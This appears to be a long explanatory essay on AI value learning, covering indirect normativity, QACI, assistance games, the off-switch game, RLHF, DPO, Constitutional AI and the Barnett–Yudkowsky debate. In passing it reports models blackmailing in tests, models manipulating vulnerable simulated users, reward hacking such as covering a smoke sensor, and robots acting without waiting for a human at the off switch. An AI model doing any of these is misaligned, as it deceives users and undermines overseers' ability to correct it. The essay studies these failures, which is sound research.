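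His objection is decisive against treating the simulated person's answer as correct whatever it is. It is weaker if the answer is only an estimate, as Muehlhauser and crazy88 argued in defence of CEV. But then the designers need a way to recognise a bad answer, which the formula doesn't provide.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) argues that the designers' own values enter through technical choices. They have to decide whose brain to model, at what age, in what environment and for how long. Even whether to include hunger is hard to decide, because hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, but the capacity to suffer also helps people sympathise with others. Any of these choices could greatly affect the answer after centuries of simulated reflection.

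### An answer nobody can compute

No real computer could run Christiano's process. One critic compared the plan to tackling global warming by first building a city on the moon to work on the problem. The plan's defenders pointed out that the AI only has to reason about the result. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives the example of the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define and very hard to compute exactly, but which mathematicians can estimate closely. Similarly, Christiano expected an AI to work out that the simulated person would disapprove of torture, since people can work this out without running the simulation.

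A commenter tested this reasoning with a variation in which the formula contains only a cryptographic hash of the brain recordings, a short code from which nobody can practically recover them. The definition still picks out the same person, and humans who know where the code came from can still tell that this person would oppose torture. But an AI that has only the formula can't. The designers therefore can't assume that an AI can draw every conclusion about its goal that they can.

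One possible reply is that the AI could notice how well people predict each other and ask them. The commenter doubted that this would help at the start. Until the AI has a usable model of a human, it's unclear what it would ask, or how anyone could explain "torture" to it in terms of the formula. Meanwhile, the AI might pursue resources to help it calculate its goal, and do a lot of damage before finding out that the simulated person would have objected.

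Christiano later worked on a definition that relied on people living in the real world under an AI's protection. He expected questions about these people to be easier for an AI to answer than questions about the abstract 2012 process. He also thought that hypothetical people in very unfamiliar conditions might reach conclusions that real people would not.

### QACI

Tamsin Leake and Julia Persson, of the alignment organisation Orthogonal, try to avoid separating the person from the universe. In their question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), a formula describes possible universes and locates the person in one of them by means of a unique block of data on a computer. The block stands for a question, and the interval is the time between the question and the person's answer. The formula replaces the block with a different question and computes what the person would have answered.

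Leake and Persson first represent the universe as a program. They consider every possible starting state of a simple quantum computer that can imitate any other, and give some states more weight than others. Two very large additional blocks of data, one from before the question and one from after it, help identify the right universe and moment.

The second step is to find the question within that universe, using a pair of programs. One splits a state of the world into the block and everything else, and the other puts a block back in. For example, suppose the entire world is the number 40719265 and the block is 719. The first program separates 719 from the remaining digits, and the second can replace it with 333 to give 40333265. The pair qualifies only if the first program can then recover 333 from the new number, and can do the same for any other block of that length. Simple, fast pairs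 get more weight, as do pairs that leave most of the world's past unchanged.

The third step is to substitute a question that nobody really asked, and Leake and Persson suggest "return a good scoring of actions". In the altered world, the person reads this question, thinks about it and writes a formal answer that gives every action available to the AI a score between 0 and 1. Nobody knows in advance what the answer will look like, so the person attaches a long code computed from the question and the answer, and the formula searches for a block with a matching code. The AI then chooses an action that it expects to score well. In Leake's earlier *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, that single action could be to run the AI again with different inputs.

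QACI needs no ratings or other examples of what the person prefers, because the person's answer conveys their values. It uses data only to locate the person. One of Christiano's hazards is that a short program meant to describe a person may describe the whole universe instead, but QACI uses such a description of the universe as its starting point. The person can also answer in ordinary surroundings, without living for centuries inside a computer. However, the designers have to trust that someone can say how to score an AI's actions after a limited time to think.

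Leake's sketch lists several ways the location step could fail. Programs that find the question in the real world may return garbage in an altered one, and the garbage could drown out the real answers. Arbitrary details of how the formula encodes programs could also affect the result. Most worryingly, hostile intelligences elsewhere in the universe, or in its future, could set up their own question-answering processes that fit the formula better than the real person does, and so take control of the AI. Leake suggests favouring matches that come before the AI and contribute to its creation. The later version with Persson favours the matching states closest in time, to guard against forged copies of the question. These precautions are reasonable, but Leake and Persson do not prove that they are enough.

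Leake calls the sketch "highly uncomputable" and hopes that an AI could approximate it with something like logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. Leake is optimistic because even a human can make some helpful guesses about which actions the process would favour. The hash objection to Christiano's process applies here too. Humans base their guesses on years of living among people, and an AI that starts from the formula might have nothing comparable.

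### Starting from the brain

In *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, June Ku describes MetaEthical.AI, a proposal that tries to extract only the standards people apply when they reason about what to value, instead of simulating the whole person. A simulation copies someone's biases along with their judgement, and Ku sees no guarantee that it would grow wiser instead of keeping its moral blind spots or slowly going insane.

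This approach assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including every adult human brain. The AI first looks for a decision-making procedure whose steps match the causal processes in a person's brain. It prefers procedures that explain the person's behaviour compactly and interpret the person charitably, as someone who reasons fairly well. It then works out what the procedure's parts mean, starting with simple sensations and building up to thoughts about their causes. Finally, it identifies the standards by which the person decides what to value and works out what they imply. If, by a smoker's own standards, she should discount cravings she wishes she didn't have, the AI discounts them even if she would give in to them in a simulation.

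Ku's proposal depends on a particular theory of what makes moral judgements correct, and one commenter preferred Christiano's because it takes no side on that question. Another doubted that a brain alone shows what its owner wants, and gave the example of a thermostat that could control either a heater or an air conditioner. An observer who sees only the thermostat can't tell whether it is meant to warm or cool the room. Ku replied that people refer to the outside world through their reasoning about what causes their sensations, and that this reasoning takes place in the brain. Even if Ku is right, the proposal still lacks the data it needs, because nobody has a complete causal model of a human brain.

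In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Cole Wyeth (2025) describes a method that researchers could at least begin to try. Uploading means making a working digital copy of a person's mind. Wyeth expects most copies to care at least somewhat about the person they came from, and doubts that anyone can build a smarter AI that serves a person well without basing it on such a copy. Since no one can yet scan a brain in enough detail, researchers would have to build the copy gradually by training a program to imitate the person.

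The program would learn to predict what the person does next from recordings of their brain and body. If the recordings were fully up to date, it could predict an action by detecting a decision the person had already made. The trainers would therefore supply older and older recordings as training went on, so that the program had to reproduce more of the thinking itself. Wyeth would train the program from scratch rather than adapt a large existing model, so that it would probably not start out much smarter than the person.

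The brain recordings also address an objection from Yudkowsky, who argues that something able to predict a person must be smarter than the person, just as an alien actress would have to be smarter than the human she plays. Such a predictor might develop goals of its own. Wyeth accepts the argument in general but says it weakens when the person's next action is nearly certain, because predicting someone then takes no more work than simulating them. Detailed recordings would bring the problem closer to that case, provided they also captured everything in the surroundings that affects the person. Wyeth calls recording the surroundings the biggest obstacle, because it would require a very carefully controlled training setting.

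The copy would also have to behave like the person in situations that the recordings never covered. A commenter pointed out that machine learning systems have long been unreliable in unfamiliar situations. Wyeth replied that they are improving quickly, but has no method that would guarantee the copy's reliability. The copy could also drift from the original as it gained its own experience, so it would have to keep studying that person. Wyeth expects imitation to produce less capable systems than current training methods do with the same computing power, which would put careful developers at a disadvantage.

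A faithful copy of a cruel person would also be cruel. Wyeth rejects the idea of shared "human values" and aims to align each system with one individual, starting with more than ten people and perhaps eventually including everyone. The others would then have to restrain any dangerous copies, as people restrain each other now. Critics feared that owners could secretly abuse copies on private servers, or that a copy with enough power could cause enormous suffering. *Computation Hazards* raises a related concern that any very accurate model of a person might itself be able to suffer. Wyeth agreed that a society of copies would need effective government, and suggested choosing the first people carefully.

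## Learning desires from what people do and choose

Nobody has a record detailed enough to rebuild a person's mind, but people regularly give evidence of what they want. They buy some things and not others, correct a helper's mistakes, and choose one answer over another. Any single piece of this evidence can mislead, but it is still worth learning from because a machine can track its uncertainty. A machine that allows for having misread someone has a reason to ask before it does anything drastic, and to stop when that person objects.

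### Weighing many possible utility functions

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, described an agent called a value learner, which has no fixed utility function. It starts with a pool of candidates and a rule that gives each one a probability in the light of the evidence. It then chooses the action with the highest value:

value of an action = Σ P(h | evidence, action) × [Σ P(U | h) × U(h)]

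Here h is a possible history, including everything the agent would do and observe, and U is one candidate utility function. The inner sum averages the candidates' scores for that history, weighting each candidate by how probable it would be once the history had happened. The outer sum averages over histories.

Suppose a household assistant doesn't know whether its owner wants to stop smoking or is content to keep smoking, like her neighbour, and gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. Buying her cigarettes is worth −10 if she wants to stop and 5 if she is content, while buying nothing is worth 0 either way. Buying them has an expected value of 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 5, or −2.5, so the assistant buys nothing.

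The assistant could also ask her. Suppose a contented smoker has an 80% chance of answering that she enjoys smoking and has no wish to stop, and a smoker who wants to stop has a 10% chance of giving the same answer. If she gives it, the probability that she is contented rises to 0.4/0.45, or about 0.89, and buying the cigarettes is now worth about 3.3. If she answers differently, the assistant still buys nothing. The chance of the first answer is 0.45, so asking is worth 0.45 × 3.3, or about 1.5, compared with 0 for not asking. The assistant asks because the answer could change what it does, even though its designers never told it to ask questions.

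Dewey's formula takes the rule for P(U | h) as given, and a bad rule can ruin the result. Suppose the assistant could pressure its owner until she said that she loved smoking. Under a sound rule, the probabilities would stay at 0.5 and the assistant would gain nothing, because a woman who wants to stop would say the same under that much pressure. Under a crude rule that treats her words as equally strong evidence however the assistant obtained them, pressure is worth 3.3 and an honest question only 1.5. Armstrong's worry about leading questions applies to any learner that uses this kind of crude rule.

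### Working back from choices to rewards

Ng and Russell's inverse reinforcement learning is one way to turn behaviour into probabilities. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues explain in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that the early methods assumed the person behaves perfectly. Under this assumption, many reward functions can make the same behaviour best, so researchers added rules for choosing among them, such as picking the function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. The assumption also makes no allowance for mistakes, so one wrong turning on the way home would rule out a reward for getting home quickly.

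Noisy rationality allows for mistakes. It assumes that people choose better options more often, with probability rising exponentially in their value:

P(A) = exp(value of A / β) / [exp(value of A / β) + exp(value of B / β)]

β measures how noisy the person's choices are. If β is 1 and options A and B are worth 2 and 1, the model predicts that the person chooses A with probability 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. The prediction depends only on the difference in worth, so options worth 102 and 101 would also give 73%. With β still at 1, a difference of 2 gives 88%. With a difference of 1 and a β of 5, the person chooses A only 55% of the time, which is close to chance.

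A learner runs this calculation backwards. Suppose it starts with even odds on two hypotheses, that A is worth 1 more than B and that B is worth 1 more than A. After the person chooses A once, the probability of the first hypothesis is 73%. After they choose A three times in a row, it is 95%. Occasional lapses also reveal how strong a preference is. If a person chooses tea over coffee 73% of the time, the learner can infer that tea is worth about 1 more to them, but if they always choose tea, it can infer only that they prefer tea.

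Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated people trying to teach a robot, and tested how much noise the robot should expect in their behaviour. An intermediate setting worked best. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing from what it saw, and one that expected perfect behaviour couldn't distinguish between the many reward functions that had the same best path.

The model also implies that small mistakes are common and large ones are rare, so it can't represent a large mistake that someone makes almost every night, as the smoker who wants to stop does. If she smokes on 29 evenings out of 30, a learner with β set to 1 infers that smoking is worth about 3.4 more to her than abstaining, since the natural logarithm of 29 is about 3.4.

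### A payoff that only the human knows

A robot could learn a person's reward function correctly and still misuse it by adopting it as its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that watches people in the morning and learns that they want coffee. The robot shouldn't start wanting coffee for itself. Its permanent aim should be to maximise the human's reward, and it should watch people to learn what that reward is.

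A second drawback of watching is that efficient behaviour is often poor teaching. Someone who makes coffee quickly never shows the robot where the spare supplies are, and a robot that only watches can't ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore proposed a game between a human and a robot, now known as an assistance game. A parameter θ describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. At each step both players act, see each other's action, and receive the same reward, which depends on the state of the world, the two actions and θ. The best pair of strategies maximizes the expected total reward, with later rewards counting somewhat less. Because the players share the reward, both gain when the human teaches the robot about θ, so neither needs a separate instruction to teach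 or learn.

In one small example, a human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. She acts first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considers only her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. A robot that assumes she chose this way concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

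The best demonstration for teaching a robot can differ from expert behaviour, and a robot that assumes it is watching an expert will misread a person who is trying to teach it. In a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward functions, the robot estimated the reward function better from demonstrations that the researchers' algorithm chose for teaching than from expert demonstrations.

Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, builds a general programme on this game, using three principles from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*:

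1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as it can.
2. At first, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

He contrasts this with what he calls the standard model of AI, in which designers write down an objective and the machine pursues it. A capable machine with a fixed objective will try to stop anyone from interfering. His everyday example is the software that chooses social media posts to get clicks. He argues that it learns to make its users more predictable as well as to suit their tastes.

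The assistant's uncertainty would make little difference without the chance of further evidence. If the assistant could never learn more about its owner, it could act on the average of its candidate utility functions, as in the first step of the cigarette example, and nobody could distinguish it from a machine with that average as its fixed goal.

### When a machine has reason to defer

A person who reaches for a robot's off switch provides evidence about what they want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot that can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

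Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that its plan is worth 10 to the human and a 30% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 4 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits for her decision and she knows what is good for her, she allows the plan when it is worth 10 and stops it otherwise. Waiting is therefore worth 0.7 × 10, or 7, on average, so the robot does best by leaving the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

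The argument depends on her decision reflecting what is good for her. If the robot thought the switch went off at random, it would have no reason to protect it. If she makes mistakes, the robot has less reason to protect the switch. With a β of 10, she allows a good plan 73% of the time and a bad one 27% of the time, and waiting is worth about 4.3, only slightly more than acting at once. With a β of 20, waiting is worth about 3.2, so the robot acts without her. This is sometimes the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

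As the robot becomes surer what she wants, its reason to wait shrinks towards zero. If it is certain, any chance that she will make a mistake is a reason to act without her. This does no harm if the robot is right. But if the possibilities it considers never included what she wants, more evidence could make it confident in the wrong one, and it would then overrule her objections as errors. The robot's deference in these models is therefore only as reliable as the set of possibilities it considers and its model of how people make decisions.

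### Building houses with an uncertain assistant

For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor by using the fact that the human already knows everything relevant. It also removed the need to assume that the human is rational. But most games still had around ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons or gemstones.

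In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) moved to a building task based on the video game Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person and an AI assistant work in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each of which can be empty or hold one of nine kinds of block. The person sees a blueprint of a house and the assistant doesn't. Both gain a point for each block that either of them places or breaks correctly, and lose one for each block placed or broken wrongly.

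A standard reinforcement learning method failed because nearly all of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, since an assistant might then gain by stopping the human from acting. Their own method separates predicting from acting. One network estimates which block belongs at each position and what the person will do next, and a search procedure uses these estimates to try out sequences of actions before choosing one.

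The assistant also needs a simulated person to train with, and noisy rationality was a poor basis for one. Three minutes into a build, a simulated person of roughly that kind had finished 79% of the house, while real people had finished 25%. Assistants trained with such models performed worst. The best simulated people combined planning with imitation of recordings from five real players, and had finished 26% after three minutes.

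With this simulated person, the final assistant built about 26% of the house and saved its partner about 65 actions out of 245. A rival assistant, which Laidlaw and colleagues trained first to predict human builders and then to imitate a human helper, built about 3%. Sixteen real people then built houses by themselves, with each AI assistant, and with an expert human helper, in varying orders. They rated the final assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, the imitator's at 1.7 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the final assistant than alone. They were impressed by how it handled corrections. When it had built a wall too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it broke the rest.

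This is good evidence that a machine can act usefully while unsure of its goal, even with an enormous number of possible goals. It is weaker evidence about human desires, because each participant had a complete and unchanging blueprint, which the smoker lacks, and the computer could score every block against it during training. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to chat assistants by writing many task descriptions, then having one language model play the user and another judge whether the assistant completed the task. The assistant's aim would then depend on how accurately the second model's judgments reflected what people want.

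### From comparisons to a tuned language model

Developers of language models have mostly relied on a simpler kind of evidence, pairwise comparisons, in which someone reads two replies to the same request and picks the better one. Comparisons can also reveal more than examples of good behaviour do. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a reward function learned from good behaviour may separate the best actions from all the rest without ranking the rest correctly. A comparison between two mediocre replies supplies some of the missing information about how to rank them.

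A reward model is a network that learns to give each reply a score, r. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, write out the formula that usually connects scores to comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r of A) / [exp(r of A) + exp(r of B)]

This is the formula for noisy rationality with β set to 1. With scores of 2 and 1, it again predicts that people prefer A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to reduce a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice people made. If the model scores the rejected reply at 2 and the preferred one at 1, it gives that choice a probability of 27%, and the penalty is 1.31. If training swaps the two scores, the penalty falls to 0.31. Because reward models use the same formula, they make the same assumption about mistakes.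 If people reliably prefer a flattering answer to a true one, the model learns to score the flattering answer higher.

The usual pipeline begins with a language model that has learned to predict text. Developers train it to imitate good replies, collect comparisons between its replies, and fit the reward model to those comparisons. Then they use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring replies more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, describes an early version that ran as a loop. The system produced behaviour, people compared short segments of it, and the learned reward function improved as the comparisons came in.

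During the last stage, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The exact solution is simple:

tuned probability of a reply ∝ starting probability × exp(r / c)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and c is the strength of the penalty. Suppose two replies start out equally likely and score 2 and 1. The tuned model gives the higher-scoring reply 73% of the time when c is 1 and 98% of the time when c is 0.25, so a weaker penalty gives the reward model more influence.

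In 2023, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues used this solution to drop the separate reward model, in a method called direct preference optimisation. They rearranged the equation so that a reply's score depends on how much tuning has changed its probability:

r = c × ln(tuned probability / starting probability) + a constant

The constant is the same for every reply to one request, so it cancels when the comparison formula takes the difference between two scores. Developers can therefore train the language model directly on the comparisons. Suppose c is 1 and training has raised the probability of the preferred reply from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowered that of the rejected one from 0.2 to 0.1. The difference in scores is ln 2 + ln 2, or 1.39, so the model implicitly predicts that people prefer the first reply 80% of the time. The method is simpler and takes less computation, but it relies on the same evidence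 and the same assumption about how people choose.

Both methods learn from uncertain evidence, but the tuned model then acts as though a single set of scores were correct, which loses what made the assistance game attractive. In the office-supplies example, acting on an average estimate is the best policy only once the robot has no more chances to learn, whereas a chat assistant has another chance with every message. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that training on ratings of single replies discourages clarifying questions, because a confident guess tends to get a better immediate rating.

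### Written principles and AI judges

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so developers have handed much of the judging to AI. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, people write a list of principles and a language model applies them. TDWI (2026) describes two phases. In the first, the model answers a request, criticises its answer against the principles and rewrites it, sometimes several times, and developers train it on the final versions. In the second, the model writes pairs of answers and another model judges which one fits the principles better. These judgements replace human comparisons, and the rest of the training process stays much the same.

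In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its model, Claude, replacing a list of separate principles with a long explanation of the values it wants Claude to have. Anthropic reports that Claude uses the document to write training material, including conversations, answers and rankings of possible responses. But people still supply some of the judgements. The *Claude Opus 5 system card* lists preference selection among the tasks of the crowd workers Anthropic engages.

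OpenAI also trains its models towards a written document, the *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how they should behave. OpenAI acknowledges that the models in use do not yet fully reflect it, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests for measuring the gap. OpenAI is wary of going further and having its models decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society. It argues that this would make it the judge of morality on a very broad scale.

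Written principles can work well as training material. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in invented situations where it had a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmail. They had Claude write conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, then rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution. Training on about 3 million tokens (pieces of words) of these conversations worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the tests. Claude misbehaved in 19% of the tests without the rewriting step, compared with about 1% with it.

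The method, however, changes where the evidence about human desires comes from. When a person compares two replies, her choice reveals something about her own preferences, whereas an AI judge's choice reveals how a model reads a document that a company wrote. The judge may read it sensibly because it has learned a great deal about people from text, but the company has already decided what to aim for. This is a reasonable way to train a well-behaved assistant, but it adds little new information about what any particular user wants.

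### What hard optimisation does to a learned reward

Some scores will be wrong, whether they come from people or from an AI judge. A reply can score highly either because it is good or because it exploits one of these errors, so a hard search for high scores will tend to find them, as with Hibbard's smiling dolls.

Suppose a reward model gives good replies scores of up to 5, but one reply in a thousand uses a trick that scores 10 and is worth −5 to the user. The reward model would look excellent on a random sample of replies. If the system writes four replies and delivers the one with the highest score, the chance that it delivers the trick is 0.4%. If it writes a thousand, the chance is 63%, although the reward model is equally accurate in both cases.

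In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A large reward model stood in for human judgement, and they trained smaller reward models on its verdicts. They then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The scores from the smaller models kept rising, while the score from the large model rose at first and then fell. When the system simply picked the best of many replies, the large model's score closely followed this curve:

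true score = d × (a − b × d)

Here d measures how far the replies have moved from those of the starting model, and a and b depend on the reward model. If a is 1 and b is 0.1, the score peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and returns to zero when d is 10. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the decline.

More recent work has found similar failures in more realistic settings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly, which would barely show in an average rating.

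While choosing training examples of good behaviour for the tests involving blackmail and sabotage, Kutasov and colleagues came across errors in a reward model that Anthropic was using to train Claude. Training on examples that an AI judge had approved cut the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%, and choosing examples by the reward model's score worked even less well. The researchers believe the reward model was poorly calibrated for such situations. Most of Claude's safety training at the time was ordinary chat, whereas the tests had Claude acting on its own with software tools. The result shows how a reward model can work well in familiar conversations and still misjudge new situations, which strong optimisation is likely to reach. The study did not measure what happens as optimisation gets stronger.

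Developers can limit the damage by keeping the tuned model close to its starting point, though it then improves less. They can also keep collecting comparisons as the system changes, so that people can reject new tricks, but only those they recognise. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues favour continuing feedback because a single round of learning may generalise badly after release.

Another approach is to make better guesses about situations that nobody has compared. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that people hold many of their values for the sake of more basic ones, so a machine could infer a value from other values as well as from behaviour. If the smoker wants to stop so she can keep up with her grandchildren, a machine might infer that she would also want treatment for a bad knee. This could reduce errors in situations the data doesn't cover, provided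 the machine has identified the basic value correctly.

Inverse reward design applies uncertainty to the reward itself. The machine treats the reward function it receives as evidence of what its designers wanted in the situations they had in mind. The assistant described earlier earns a point for every hour in which a sensor detects no smoke. Its designers were picturing a home with an uncovered sensor, which would detect no smoke only when she wasn't smoking. The assistant can infer that they may have meant to reward either the sensor reading or her not smoking, so it has a reason not to cover the sensor. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports experiments in which this method reduced such undesirable behaviour. As with the robot with the off switch, this protection works only if the right interpretation is among those the assistant considers.

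## Relying on what language models already know about human desires

A language model learns a great deal about people during pretraining, before developers collect any preference comparisons. It learns to predict very large amounts of text, including advice columns, diaries and forums where smokers describe how they quit, and it can't predict such text well without some grasp of what the writers want. On one view, pretraining therefore produces a good model of human desires, and developers need only a small further signal to make an AI act on it.

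### Why a small signal might be enough

A system that understands people well can infer a fairly definite goal from the instruction "help her get what she wants", which would be useless to a system that knows nothing about people, so developers have little to add. In the extreme case, a model would learn from unlabelled text how people evaluate its work, and developers would need only a handful of human judgements to show it that the result of that evaluation is what it should aim for.

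There are also practical reasons to expect modest data needs. Larger models learn a new task from fewer examples, especially after pretraining. Developers tune a model in many rounds, and data quality may matter most in the last few. Models can also do much of the reasoning about which outputs are good for people, as they do in Constitutional AI.

Other considerations suggest that more data would be needed. Reinforcement learning from scratch takes tens or hundreds of millions of samples, typically single steps of play, to master a simple video game, because each score carries so little information. Pretrained models start far ahead, but complex tasks may still require many samples. Training could become unstable if models supply most of the judgements. A model that knows exactly how people evaluate it may also find the evaluation easier to exploit, and keeping the details secret would not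 help for long, since a capable model could work out most of them. Developers may also need to specify more about how tasks should be done as models take on harder and more specialised jobs.

How developers organise the work depends on how many judgements they need. They could scrutinise each of a thousand judgements and consult the public about the contentious ones. Collecting millions would require them to train and check a large workforce, and to guard against people who deliberately give bad answers.

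Alignment researchers disagreed widely about how much human feedback to aim for. One suggested under a few hundred hours, to keep the cost of safety low, but admitted to relying on intuition. Another replied that recent systems had already used thousands of hours, and expected developers to be willing to spend more than 1% of total training costs on alignment, which would pay for over a hundred times as much feedback as they were using.

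Counting hours doesn't account for the fact that many different policies can fit the same judgements equally well, and that some of these policies are bad. A small set of judgements is enough only if pretraining has left the model disposed to settle on a good policy.

### Barnett's argument

In 2023, Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, should make people more optimistic about aligning AI. He addressed the argument mainly to Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

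He distinguishes between understanding human values, identifying them, and caring about them. An AI understands human values if it contains an accurate model of them. Understanding alone is of no use to developers, because the AI might lie about what it knows or stay silent. Value identification requires a function that people can consult and that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an ordinary person does. An AI cares about human values if it acts to bring about the good outcomes.

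Barnett claimed progress on identification because GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what its users meant, even when their words left room for a perverse reading. He expected that developers would soon be able to ask a later model whether any given outcome was good or bad, and use its answers as an adequate human value function. In a 2017 talk, Soares had described the broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which floods the room after Mickey Mouse orders it to fill a cauldron, as "pretty realistic" for a fictional AI. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail in that way. As he read them, MIRI's researchers had expected both specifying good outcomes and making an AI care about them to be hard, so he thought they should be more hopeful once one of the two turned out easier.

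Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that it had solved identification completely. He argued that Yudkowsky's own essay on wishes does not require a superintelligence to have a better guide than an average person's judgement, since the essay treats the missing information as the judgements the wisher would make. Yudkowsky has also written that he would settle for an AI that doesn't kill everyone, even if its values were far from perfect.

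### Knowing is not caring

Yudkowsky replied under *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that Barnett had measured progress on the wrong problem. He wrote that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He argued that the complexity of human wishes matters because all of it has to get into the AI's preferences. Nobody can reliably put even one chosen bit of information there, and a large, intricate goal is harder still. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be useful if anyone could build the machine but are no reason to expect that anyone will.

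When a language model mispredicts the next word, it gets a worse score, and training adjusts it. But two systems with opposite goals can make equally good predictions, so accuracy alone doesn't push either towards the better goal.

MIRI's side sums up its view as "the genie knows but doesn't care", a phrase from an essay by Bensinger. He was answering critics who thought that any AI clever enough to be dangerous would understand what its makers meant. Bensinger agreed, but argued that programmers have to give the AI a goal earlier, while it is too simple to follow instructions that depend on this understanding. Its later understanding gives it no reason to replace that goal with the one they intended.

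Barnett reads the slogan as a warning about writing down the wrong goal, because Bensinger's genie faithfully pursues the goal it was given. Language models also change the order of events, because they could follow instructions about human values years before anyone had built a superintelligence, while developers could still retrain them. Yudkowsky conceded that he had not expected anything like GPT-4, and that this made his earlier explanations easy to misread once it appeared.

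*If AIs are trained on human data*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), accepts that human text makes human concepts more prominent in an AI, but adds that "this doesn't help much". It gives the analogy of a million monkeys at typewriters, who are astronomically more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet* with the typos corrected than the works of Shakespeare, but still won't produce either. Similarly, training on human text might give an AI some drive loosely related to kindness, but caring in exactly the right way is a narrow target. The analogy is convincing if training selects goals almost blindly. However, developers choose their examples with a goal in mind, and they can measure how precisely those examples shape the result.

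Yudkowsky and Barnett each say the other has misread him. In his 2024 note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky pointed out that the story isn't about an AI, so it can't be a failed forecast of what AI would understand. Barnett objects that Yudkowsky rebutted a claim Barnett had explicitly disowned and didn't address the one he had made about identification. According to another participant's summary, which Barnett accepted, human values once looked like a tiny target that an AI would never hit by chance, but a few lines of code can now point to them by telling the AI to ask GPT what is good.

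A critic replied that a few lines of code could also tell the AI to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers. Barnett's defenders thought the comparison unfair because a stranger lacks context and thinks too slowly to follow a superintelligence's plans, while a language model built into the AI could share the AI's information and keep pace. But unless the AI cares about more than the answers themselves, it still has a reason to tamper with whatever supplies them, or to search for plans that the language model wrongly approves.

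Another commenter argued that a short pointer to human values doesn't help if the pointers to rival goals, such as predicting text accurately or getting high scores, are just as short. Suppose training favours simple goals and halves a goal's chances for every extra bit needed to specify it. If human values take 1,000 bits and a rival that performs equally well in training takes 990, the rival is 2^10, or about 1,000, times as likely. A better model of the world might cut these lengths to 100 and 90 bits, but the rival would still be about 1,000 times as likely.

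Some of the disagreement is about what "values" means. GPT-4 could already supply many of the answers people give when asked about their values. But "values" can also mean what people would want after long reflection, and nobody has a set of correct answers about that to check a model against.

One of Barnett's defenders also asked how anyone knows that a language model merely predicts human preferences and has none of its own, and what would count as evidence. A sceptic accepted that current models care about people's preferences in some sense, but doubted that they do so robustly. Caring would be robust if no other aim competed with it, it carried over to new situations, and it survived much stronger optimisation, and researchers can begin to test each of these conditions.

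### Small sets of good examples

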